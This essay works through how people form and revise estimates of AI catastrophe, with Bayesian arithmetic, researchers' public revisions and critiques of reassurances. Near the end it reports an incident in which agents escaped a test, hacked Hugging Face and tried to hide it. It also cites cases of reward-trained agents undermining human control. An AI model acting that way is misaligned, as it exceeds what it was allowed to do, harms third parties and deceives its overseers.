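It also helps to imagine the same evidence with the opposite result. Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, and their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 5%. Someone who finds this comforting can ask how they would have reacted to a median of 60%. If they would have dismissed the survey for its low response rate, they are relying on it too much now. A frightened person who dismisses the 5% figure can likewise ask whether they would have dismissed 60% for the same reason.

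These questions are harder to answer honestly once the result is known, so it is better to write down beforehand what would raise or lower the estimate. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) advises people to work out what they expect to see before reacting to other people's alarm. One reader replied that the right blogs could probably make him equally worried about climate change or hyperinflation, and thought he might need to decide on his own what it should take to convince him.

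Doing this can reveal that an estimate is already too low. In 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, Carlsmith imagined someone who put the chance of doom at 10%. This person also thought it 80% likely that GPT-6 would be "scary smart", and would have put doom at 50% on meeting such a model. If they kept 10% for the case where the model was unimpressive, their estimate should already have been

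0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 42%

They had failed to account for a fear they could predict. They should also decide in advance, as a separate question, whether to trust that fear.

A dated record of estimates makes all of this easier to check, because people tend to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were. Each entry needs the estimate, the outcome and deadline it refers to, the reasons for it, and what would raise it. From such a record, the teacher might notice that she has lowered her estimate four times this year, each time on the morning after a sleepless night and never after reading anything new.

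She can also ask whether she would bet on the new figure. An ordinary bet on extinction is pointless because nobody could collect the winnings, but a loan can test her belief instead. Suppose someone offers the teacher £60 now in return for £100 at the end of 2036, provided everyone is still alive. Ignoring interest and inflation, if the chance of extinction by then were 50%, she would expect to repay £50 on average and should accept. At 10%, she would expect to repay £90 and should refuse. If the offer still tempts her, and not because she needs the money, she may not believe her new estimate.

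One test for someone who has lowered her estimate of AI catastrophe is to imagine advising a friend who is about to give up a secure job because of AI. People often say soothing things to friends, so she should picture a friend who will act on the number and hold her responsible for it. If she would tell the friend 30%, she should explain to herself why she has written down 10%.

### A promise to reconsider in 2028

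In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in June 2025, a writer who goes by Valentine proposed that members of a forum much concerned with AI risk commit in advance to pausing and seriously reconsidering their focus on doom if they reached 2028 and the situation felt "basically like it does today". He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level. Investors give the order in advance because they expect to find excuses for holding on later.

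Valentine suspected that some people's dread came from old emotional pain that they were projecting onto a real problem. If so, the danger would always seem to be growing and imminent. He admitted he wasn't sure of this. Another commenter suggested, more mundanely, that a person might cling to doom because the end of the world is a good excuse to ignore unpaid bills and dirty dishes.

Committing in advance is a good idea, but the condition was too vague. With about a year to go, the spread of AI agents and AI-assisted research has already changed the situation a great deal since June 2025, so the condition for pausing, taken literally, will probably not be met. But Valentine also wrote that people should reconsider if they saw more signs of "increasing direness" than of actual doom, and anyone who thinks the September panic was overblown could say that this has happened. If both sides can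 claim in January 2028 that they were right, the commitment won't change anyone's mind.

Commenters also objected to the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts expected the decisive period to fall between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly surprise them. How much it should reassure someone depends on when they expected the danger. Suppose two people both put the chance of doom this century at 50%. One thinks that 40 of those 50 percentage points fall before 2028, and the other thinks that only 5 do. If everyone is still alive in 2028, their estimates should be

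- the person who expected early doom: 10 / 60 = 17%
- the person who expected later doom: 45 / 95 = 47%

Valentine's deadline would be a fair test for the first of these people but nearly useless for the other. Another commenter added that slow progress would be evidence that superintelligence was further off, but not that it would be safe. Valentine conceded that he hadn't engaged with people's actual forecasts. Judging by a later exchange in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he no longer favoured the policy as written.

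More usefully, he asked what people would expect to observe if distress, rather than evidence, were driving the talk of doom. One commenter suggested that people would spend more time arguing about when AI will arrive than the question's practical importance justifies, because a countdown is so gripping. People can check that now, without waiting for 2028.

A better commitment would name an observable event and say what follows from its presence and its absence. The teacher, now at 10%, might write that she will go to 20% if an AI company publicly admits before January 2028 that it lost control of a model for more than a week. If she gives this a 15% chance, the conservation rule tells her where to go if it doesn't happen:

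(0.10 − 0.15 × 0.20) / 0.85 = 8.2%

A quiet year should therefore lower her estimate a little. A larger drop would be justified only if she had thought trouble more likely, or had committed to raising her estimate more if it came.

### Is it wrong to believe something because it is comforting?

In his 1877 essay on the ethics of belief, the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford argues that a person can be wrong to hold a belief even if it turns out to be true. He describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. The owner has doubts, but reminds himself that the ship has always come home safely, and sincerely comes to believe that it is sound. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford holds him guilty because he gained his confidence "by stifling his doubts", and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived. By the same reasoning,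 the teacher was wrong to revise her estimate the way she did on Sunday night, even though she ended up with the right number.

Clifford also claims, in a passage reproduced on the quotations site WIST, that a person who even wishes to hold one view can't investigate it as fairly as a person in real doubt. This is a sensible warning, but nobody can be neutral about whether their own family survives, so if a wish disqualified people, hardly anyone could form an opinion about AI risk.

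William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896), arguing that people may let their hopes decide a question when evidence can't settle it, the choice is important, and they can't avoid choosing. He was thinking mainly of religious faith. He also thought that believing something sometimes helps make it true, as when people make friends by trusting that others will like them.

James gives a frightened person less permission to believe what comforts them than they might hope. The question of AI doom is important, and evidence can't settle it yet, but nobody has to choose between believing in doom and believing in safety. They can believe, for example, that the chance of doom is 10%. A teacher's confidence also doesn't make AI safer. It may make her a better teacher and parent, but she may be able to get that benefit without changing her estimate.

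Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means using it as a premise when deciding what to do. A barrister can build a defence on a client's innocence while doubting it. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* discusses cases such as a sick person who may be more likely to recover if they believe, despite the evidence, that they will. It proposes that practical reasons in such cases support accepting the claim instead of believing it. Even Clifford allowed for something like this, recognising the need for working hypotheses and assumptions, according to the description of a modern edition of his essay (Clifford, 1999).

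The teacher can therefore plan her lessons, pension and summer holiday on the assumption that the world will still be there, while still recording 10% in her notebook. The assumption is harmless for most of her decisions because she would make the same choices at 10% as at zero. It becomes harmful if she relies on it for decisions where the risk matters, such as how to vote on AI regulation, or if after a year of living by it she starts to treat it as evidence about the risk.

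Other people may need to act on a gloomier assumption than the one they believe. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous should test it as though it is dangerous, much as a careful shipowner inspects an old ship he expects to find sound. Outside work, she can still assume that her children will grow up.

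## Why have AI researchers changed their estimates in public?

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, announced that he had cut his estimate of existential risk this century from 20% to about 1%. The estimate covered extinction or permanent ruin from every cause, including AI, war and engineered diseases. So many people asked him why that 80,000 Hours raised the question in a January 2020 interview. He said he had taken the 20% from Toby Ord, a philosopher he greatly respects, and had stopped deferring to Ord when he began writing a book and wanted to work out his own view.

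MacAskill isn't an AI researcher, and neither are several others who have publicly explained changing their minds about AI. Some became more worried and some less. A frightened reader who hears only the new estimate can't tell whether the person learned something about AI, changed their method or started measuring something else.

### Changing whom to believe

When MacAskill lowered his estimate from 20% to 1%, his odds fell from 1:4 to 1:99, a factor of about 25. The drop came from a change in how he formed the estimate. Evidence about the fate of humanity strong enough to cause it would have been remarkable. He thought people should ask whether 1% was right instead of why the number had changed so much.

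He had several arguments for it. Judging by the past century, he didn't want to go above 0.1% for the next eighty years, though other considerations pushed him higher. He also thought governments had enormous reasons to prevent extinction. A one-percentage-point risk of extinction means 3 million expected deaths among 300 million Americans. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so removing that risk would be worth $30 trillion to the United States alone. He also thought societies were usually too cautious about dangerous new technology, except in wartime.

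Robert Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, thought it was overconfident to be 99% sure that humanity would get through such a chaotic century. Once they set AI aside, Wiblin mostly agreed, because wars and diseases nearly always leave survivors somewhere, whereas an AI with the goal of killing everyone could search for them. MacAskill answered that the best-known argument for AI doom, in which a very powerful machine takes a command too literally, didn't fit modern systems, because developers start with a weak system and improve it gradually, so they can watch how it behaves. He knew of newer arguments, but thought nobody had yet published a thorough case for them.

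In his *Ask Me Anything*, an online question session, MacAskill complained that people who worry about the long-term future defer too much. He feared information cascades, in which people adopt the view of those before them and their agreement then looks like extra evidence. He said he had done this himself. Until 2019 he had taken his view from Ord, so their shared worry was not evidence from two independent experts.

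Thinking for oneself can raise the estimate as well as lower it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* is a forum post whose writer also deferred less than before, and his estimate went up.

### What newer AI systems changed

MacAskill has since become more worried about AI. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* he put the chance of an AI takeover this century at about 3%. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours he said he had "really changed" his view on timelines, and that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He said the "crazy advances" in AI were one reason he was concentrating on the subject.

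MacAskill gave his next figure in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a response to his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on exactly what one means by it. That is at least as high as his old figure for all dangers combined.

The reply had portrayed MacAskill as fairly relaxed about AI. Its writer later admitted that he still partly associated MacAskill with "the past version of himself", who was mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. The writer follows the debate for a living, so a worried person who finds the 1% figure online could easily make the same mistake.

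Paul Christiano has also become more alarmed. For years he was the best-known optimist among people who worked on AI safety, although his optimism was modest. He later worked on AI standards for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

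The two figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. If there is a 4% chance in the first year, the chance for the following two years, given that nothing has gone wrong by then, is

(0.15 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 11.5%

or about 6% a year. Both figures are for irreversible loss of control, not extinction.

Much of Christiano's concern comes from two developments. AI may soon do all the work of AI researchers, and he thinks the resulting feedback could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Companies also train AI agents by rewarding them for results, and he cites recent incidents as evidence that this can lead agents to undermine human control, a danger that had been mostly theoretical before then.

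MacAskill expects a slower acceleration. His best guess is that fully automated research would squeeze three to five years of progress into one, and he suspects this explains much of his disagreement with more pessimistic colleagues. He still gives a 10–20% chance to much larger accelerations. They therefore disagree partly about how much progress will speed up, which people may be able to observe, though perhaps not early enough to be useful.

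Christiano's readers argued about whether social pressure had affected his statement. One commenter said his tone was softer than it would have been if he weren't a director of the organisation, while another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Both could be right. A person joining a company's board has reasons to sound measured, so if the role distorted his figures at all, it probably made them too low. But he may also have joined partly because he was alarmed.

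Other upward revisions are harder to explain. Carlsmith went from about 5% in April 2021 to more than 10% in May 2022, and the one-sentence note recording the change includes no reason. The two figures are comparable because he kept the same outcome (an existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI) and deadline (2070). In a 2023 conversation about predictable updating, he said he had noticed that he and others became more worried after trying an impressive new system. That may be part of the explanation, but it isn't a reason others can check.

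Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a much smaller change in late 2021. He had assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six claims and got 3%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had since decided his probability was too low for the fourth claim, that some AI systems would seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Correcting it raised his estimate to about 4%. Because the probabilities multiply, this means he raised the claim's probability by a third, for example from 45% to 60%. He called the difference between his figure and Carlsmith's tiny compared with their uncertainty.

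### Bengio's optimism

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has changed direction twice. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says ChatGPT made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. By 2023 he felt "desperate" and estimated a 20% chance that AI would turn out catastrophic.

Three years later Bengio was more hopeful "by a big margin", according to *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). He had founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. It would make honest predictions about the world but have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive or manipulate anyone. People could use it for research, or to watch over AI systems that act by themselves. Bengio said he was very confident that such a system is possible and increasingly confident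 that researchers can build it in a reasonable number of years.

That is a new argument about a technical solution, and he didn't attach a new p(doom) to it. The two can move by very different amounts. Suppose a researcher gives a 25% chance of doom if companies don't use a safe design and 2% if they do. She thinks that if such a design exists in time, there is an even chance that they will use it. If she becomes much more hopeful about the design, and raises the chance that it will exist in time from 30% to 80%, her estimates are

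- before: 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 25% = 22%
- after: 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 25% = 16%

If she thought companies had only a one-in-ten chance of adopting the design, the same good news would take her from 24% to 23%.

The obvious weak point of Scientist AI is adoption. Goldman reports that most leading companies are instead moving towards agents that act by themselves, and that Bengio calls the commercial pressure to automate work "irresistible". Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, mentions critics who think Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough, since people could still misuse it to dominate others. Fortune also quotes him saying that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it matters.

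He has been unusually open about his feelings. He told Goldman that people suppress thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are, and that he had done this when thinking about his own research until he considered whether his children would have a future. Fear for his family made him look at evidence he had been avoiding. His hope deserves the same suspicion as his earlier complacency, because he now runs an organisation that depends on the problem being solvable. Other researchers can still examine the design regardless of his feelings.

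### New views of companies and governments

Some people change their estimates because they come to expect institutions to behave better or worse, even if they think the technology is as dangerous as before. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum said in 2025 that his p(doom) had fallen from perhaps 5% to 1% over a couple of years. Many of his reasons were about politics and business. He thought AI revenue would probably be spread across many companies, making them easier for governments to control, and that the public's growing dislike of AI would encourage regulation.

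He listed five considerations that lowered the risk, three that raised it and three that could go either way. One reader couldn't see how these added up to a fall from 5% to 1%. The complaint is fair, because if the eight considerations with a clear direction were equally strong, three on each side would cancel out and the remaining two would each have to more than halve the odds. The commentator had written the post in about half an hour and warned that he might be very wrong. He still considered AI a very serious issue.

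Scott Alexander, also a commentator, explained why he *didn't* revise. In Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for humans to stop. He had settled on a p(doom) of 20% before he considered a pause realistic. If a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should fall to

0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 0% = 12%

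But he doesn't think it would. A pause is most likely in futures that were already going fairly well, and much of its effect would be to delay the dangerous moment. So his estimate without a pause is a few points above 20%, his estimate allowing for one is a few points below, and he rounds both to 20%.

He then admits that he may be too attached to the number, which has "socially useful properties" because it sounds neither too high nor too low. Many people probably feel a similar attachment, but few admit it. Social pressure can therefore explain a steady estimate as much as a changing one.

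Alexander's figures also show how a reader could invent a revision that never happened. His 20% is the chance that the first AIs beyond human control would want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a further 30% chance that AI permanently curtails humanity's potential in some other way, for example by serving an abhorrent regime. Counting both gives

20% + 0.80 × 30% = 44%

Someone who read "20%" one month and "44%" the next might conclude that Alexander had panicked, when only the definition had changed.

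### A later date isn't a lower chance

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. AI wipes out humanity in one of its two endings, and governments intervene in time in the other. Around the end of that year, he and his colleagues said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. They now expected AI to do AI research by itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034.

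eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) announced that a "Leading AI Doomsayer" was rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End", and suggested reeling in the panic. But as the article itself acknowledges, the update made no prediction about whether or when AI would destroy humanity. Kokotajlo had changed his forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. Whether people survive its arrival is a separate question.

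Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence causes human extinction soon after somebody builds it, whenever that is. She used to give a 60% chance that somebody would build it by the end of 2031, and she lowers that to 20%. Her chance of it happening by 2100 stays at 95%. Her estimates of extinction from superintelligence are

- by the end of 2031: 0.60 × 20% = 12% before, and 0.20 × 20% = 4% after
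- by 2100: 0.95 × 20% = 19% both before and after

Her relief about the next few years is justified. If she has young children, the difference between 2031 and 2045 may matter enormously to her. But if she tells a friend that her p(doom) has fallen by two-thirds, he will probably misunderstand her.

A delay lowers her figure for the century only if people use the extra time well. The forum commentator expected roughly that, since slower progress would give governments more time to regulate. If she agreed and cut the 20% to 15%, her estimate for 2100 would fall to about 14%. But MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that *faster* progress now is safer, although he often changes his mind. One of his reasons is that society would recognise the danger earlier. A later date could therefore raise or lower the risk.

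The relief also depended on a forecast that others soon challenged. By September 2026, Christiano was citing OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to take over AI research entirely within 18 months, by early 2028. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years. Someone who had felt safe until the 2030s because of the January headlines would have had to start worrying again, while someone whose estimate for the century had never changed would have been less surprised.

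### What a frightened reader can infer

When someone gave both an old and a new figure, we can calculate how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the change by itself.

| Who | Old and new estimate | Outcome | Change in the odds | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2019 | 20% to 1% | Existential catastrophe from any cause this century | Divided by 25 | Stopped deferring to Ord |
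| Writer of the 17.42% post, 2025–26 | 3.38% to 17.42% | Doom from AI | Multiplied by 6 | Deferred less, and raised some of his own probabilities |
| Forum commentator, 2025 | 5% to 1% | Doom from AI | Divided by 5 | Mostly politics and business |
| Carlsmith, 2021–22 | 5% to over 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 | At least doubled | None in the note |
| Shah, 2021 | 3% to 4% | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 | Multiplied by 1.3 | Had judged one claim too low |

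The two largest changes happened mainly because people decided to trust others less. Shah's change, which has the clearest link to a particular claim, was the smallest. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a good reason not to assume that a large revision reflects important news about AI. They also show that these estimates are unstable, even among people who have thought about the subject for years.

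A researcher's new estimate is often more useful to a reader than the direction of the change. Suppose a man puts the chance of doom at 5% and reads that a respected researcher has gone from 50% to 20%. He may feel relieved, but if he defers to the researcher at all, he should raise his own estimate. A woman who puts the chance at 40% and learns that Carlsmith has risen to just over 10% has some reason to lower hers. Headlines about researchers who changed their minds make this easy to miss, because they emphasise the change over the new estimate.

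They also make it easy to collect changes in only one direction. Neither Kokotajlo nor Bengio had published a lower probability of doom when articles about them appeared eight days apart in January 2026, but anyone who read both articles could have concluded that the experts were calming down. Eight months later, someone reading Christiano's statement beside Evan Hubinger's could have drawn the opposite conclusion. The economics commentator Noah Smith had also become more worried, partly because of AI agents, as he explained in a debate with the doom podcast host Shapira. A fair collection has to include all of these people, along with those whose views haven't changed.

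Even a complete collection of public revisions would be a skewed sample. Someone whose estimate is still 5% after another year of reading has little to announce, and someone who depends on an employer or a circle of friends may keep an unwelcome revision private. Repeated surveys that ask the same people the same question would be much better evidence of how expert opinion is changing.

A reader can use the reason behind a published revision if it is a good one and they haven't already counted it. The father who worked his way to 4% never relied on Toby Ord, so MacAskill's decision to stop relying on Ord gives him no reason to change his estimate. But if the father hadn't heard about the incidents that worried Christiano, in which AI agents acted against their developers' wishes, he should look at what happened and may have to raise his estimate. If he had already counted those incidents,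 he needs to adjust only for the weight he gives to Christiano's judgement.

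## Do the reassurances offered to the public hold up?

The father could also ignore the researchers and look for somebody who says that everything will be fine. By the autumn of 2026, plenty of people were saying so. In October, *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) told readers of Fortune that humanity's death "is not coming", that everyone telling this story is selling something, and that "the most magical age in human history" is arriving. The promise of a magical age also sounds rather like a sales pitch, and nobody knows enough to be that certain.

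Most published reassurances combine a claim about the danger with advice on how to live, and a reader who doubts the claim may still be able to use the advice.

### Boaz Barak's "You will be OK"

Boaz Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team. Around New Year 2026, a post about turning 20 in the "probable pre-apocalypse" made him worry about the young people on LessWrong, an online forum whose members think a lot about AI risk. He replied there with *You will be OK*.

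Barak declined to debate p(doom). He wrote that if people can't influence a probability *X* of doom, they should concentrate on the remaining 1 − *X*. Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of total nuclear war and still went about their lives. Where people have some control, he advised taking sensible precautions, such as wearing a seat belt in a car, and then putting the danger out of mind. He thought societies should worry about doom unless its probability is practically 0, but individuals can spend most of their time not worrying unless it is practically 1.

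He also expected AI to improve continuously but unevenly, so the world would still need people for at least several decades. He said he was deeply unsure of this and told readers to hold companies, including his own, accountable for preparing for the worst.

So many readers objected to the title that he added an explanation on 1 January. He meant "you will be OK" as a prediction that the most likely outcome is a vast improvement in most people's lives. He also meant it as a working hypothesis for people to live by from day to day, because dwelling on outcomes they can't control does them no good. He admitted that "most likely" belonged in the title, but kept the short version.

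Like the teacher who plans her lessons and her pension, a person can act on the working hypothesis without believing it. Some simple algebra shows how far it stretches. Suppose someone has two options, and the first is better by *S* if there is no catastrophe and by *D* if there is one. On average, the first option is better by

(1 − *X*) × *S* + *X* × *D*

If the choice makes no difference in a catastrophe, *D* is zero and the better option is the same at every *X* below 1, as Barak says. But many choices make a difference before the catastrophe. Suppose saving for retirement is 10 units better than spending the money now if the world continues, and 5 units worse if it ends. Saving is then better only if *X* is below two-thirds. The rule also fails for anyone whose choice could change *X*.

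### What Barak's readers objected to

One reader liked the advice but didn't think anybody could honestly and confidently say "You will be OK." The reader also pointed out that an unlikely outcome can deserve thought. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, but the risk is a good reason not to smoke. Barak pointed to his remark about seat belts, which the reader had missed. The remark answers this objection for dangers people can reduce, but few individuals can do much to reduce the risk of extinction.

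Another reader argued that someone who won't discuss p(doom) should allow for a very wide range, such as 10–90%, and that the honest title would then be "You might be okay." Barak's prediction does need some estimate, because calling an outcome the most likely one requires comparing it with the others.

Several readers thought Barak's job influenced his view. One suspected that AI companies select for extreme optimism. Another, a young person who felt adrift, compared him to someone on a hill saying that a seaside village would survive a tsunami. Barak agreed that he was materially comfortable, but replied that no hill is high enough to escape extinction and that he was standing on a "2 inch mound of sand". This is a good answer to the claim that he has less to lose, but people who share a danger can still be too hopeful about it, particularly if they are paid to prevent it. Barak called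 himself "obviously biased" in a later discussion about whether safety researchers should work for AI companies.

The longest argument began when an employee of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Barak that uncertainty is "not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem". In an ordinary recession, people know roughly what to prepare for. A young person with few savings must now prepare for two possible worlds, one in which AI changes little and one in which it does most of the work. They can't afford to bet on both, and they can't ask the experts which to expect because the experts disagree. Barak at first thought the worry was about extinction, but it was mostly about careers, and he then conceded that he had addressed "only part, and maybe not the most important part" of people's worries. They ended up disagreeing mainly about politics, since Barak was more hopeful that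 democracies would spread the benefits of AI.

Uncertainty may be a good reason to lower an 80% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, but it also makes it harder to choose a degree or a job. This is a serious objection to stressing uncertainty in order to feel calm.

A reader who had worked with hospice patients said that the most peaceful ones were typically those who had fully accepted they were dying. Barak strongly disagreed with the comparison because he considers doom much too unlikely. His reply would do little to reassure someone who considers it likely. Barak (2026) had the same problem in May with *AI is a Meteor. Don't Be a Dinosaur*, an op-ed urging students to adapt to AI. He told a critic with a p(doom) of 92% to read it as advice for the other 8%. The critic answered that it applied to only 3%, because in the other 5% governments would soon ban large training runs.

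### Is extinction a story told by the AI industry?

Four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, dismissed such announcements as based on "literally nothing" and called them a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation. She had shared a sceptical thread about the post and received many messages in response. Some came from anxious people, and others asked what a company gains by saying that its industry may end humanity, which she thought was a fair question.

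Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that by talking about future catastrophe, executives make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and make themselves look like the only people who can control their creations. His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models but did not observe it themselves. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules.

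ChatGPT's release a few months earlier is a simpler explanation for the timing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with the tobacco and nuclear industries, which played down their dangers. But if businesses normally deny that their products could kill people, an AI company may be an exception because the people running it believe the warning. Other technology executives behave much more like the tobacco companies. If fear were such good marketing, Jensen Huang would have good reason to spread it, because his company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips used to train large AI models. Yet he told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

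Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical. He believes that Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but complains that journalists didn't question them properly. In October, he argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose work nobody else can understand. The industry's influence may help explain why the warnings spread, but it can't be where the idea began, because Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, before OpenAI existed.

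Coxon also does not seem to be profiting from fear. According to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). That request seems unlikely to be advertising, although established companies can benefit from rules that hold back their rivals.

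### What a speaker's motive can show

Suppose a woman puts the chance of doom at 5%. She reads Hubinger's post and judges that he would be four times as likely to write it if the danger were real. Her odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, and her estimate rises to 17%. Tenbarge then convinces her that people at AI companies would issue such warnings whether or not there was any danger. The post now has a Bayes factor of 1, so she should go back to 5%.

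Even if the warning is worthless, she has no reason to lower her estimate to 1%. A warning would be evidence of safety only if companies were more likely to give one when there was no danger. Motives also matter less when she can check the argument herself. If Hubinger had published a proof, his salary wouldn't affect whether it was correct.

People can also easily distrust whatever a company says. Axios observes that when people hear that today's AI will transform their lives, they look at their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about, and when they hear that tomorrow's AI may be vastly more powerful, they ask why anyone is racing to build it. If someone would distrust either message, their distrust of one is very little evidence about the danger.

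### The critics' other arguments

Ball's objection that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air" is fair, and Hinton has said much the same of all such estimates. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof, specific examples or proposals for new laws. In his post, Coxon told the public what some insiders believed but added little evidence that they were right.

Frightening anecdotes can also leave out what people did. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a much-repeated story about GPT-4 that OpenAI published without mentioning the human prompts and interventions behind it. Ball makes a similar point about the summer's most alarming incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents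 a route to the internet. People could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention.

Mitchell is right that this makes OpenAI responsible, but that isn't very reassuring, because careless engineers could cause a catastrophe. Writing on the same day as Ball, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, emphasised that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, using message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, though that is only her impression. Someone who has heard only Ball's account or only Futrelle's should read the other before revising their estimate.

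Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Lawmakers and funders may still be distracted. That would be a reason to talk about other harms too, but it would not change the chance of extinction.

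### Does surviving the Cold War show anything about AI?

Pinker (2026) takes the title *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* from a cheerful 1959 Tom Lehrer song about nuclear annihilation. Barak had used the nuclear comparison as advice, and it works well as advice. Millions of people raised families under a threat they could do almost nothing about, and most would have gained little by thinking about it all day.

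The comparison is much weaker as evidence that frightening dangers turn out to be harmless. The world has now gone about 80 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of one is the same every year, that record is easy to interpret:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 98% |

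Eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against an annual risk of 5%. But that record is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%, so we can't infer from it whether nuclear war in the next 80 years is unlikely or more likely than not.

The record for AI is even weaker evidence. In 2026, Barak agreed with his critic that no existing model could cause human extinction. If so, people would have survived the years since ChatGPT appeared whether or not future models will be deadly, so their survival is hardly evidence either way.

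One of Barak's readers objected to the nuclear comparison for a different reason. People can prepare for nuclear war, the reader argued, and the belief that "either it doesn't happen or we all die" had led governments to invest far too little in recovery. Others asked how anyone would grow food in a nuclear winter or without phosphate fertiliser. Barak replied that in the 1970s the United States had abandoned plans to build fallout shelters for most of its citizens. He allowed that this may have been a mistake, but still thought people were wise not to live in fear. The reader's objection also applies to AI disasters short of extinction, because people who put the danger out of mind could neglect preparations that would help.

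Pinker had made a broader case against doomsday thinking in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. A Harvard professor who had worked on preventing nuclear war for almost 40 years replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that Pinker "taps into the need we all have to reassure ourselves". That may be true, but like the argument about industry hype, it doesn't show that the claim is false.

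### Failed predictions of the end

In 1963, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told Playboy that the odds were "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey cites this alongside Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s and a forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct by 2000, and concludes that people should be sceptical of fears about AI. The Pessimists Archive (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, who had predicted that "the end will come" within 15 years.

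These failed predictions count against the people who made them. Russell's odds implied a 25% chance of survival. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance implied a 95% chance of survival, so humanity's survival to 2000 favours that person's estimate over Russell's by a factor of 3.8. The factor would be smaller if we accounted for the fact that only survivors can check such a forecast.

But Bailey chose his examples because they had failed. A fair list would also include the engineers who correctly warned against launching *Challenger*. Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. Fear of nuclear war, for example, presumably made governments more careful. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which looks for a common pattern in predictions of technological doom, accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be evaluated separately.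 The long record of false alarms is therefore a good reason to start with a low estimate, but it can't refute a specific argument about AI.

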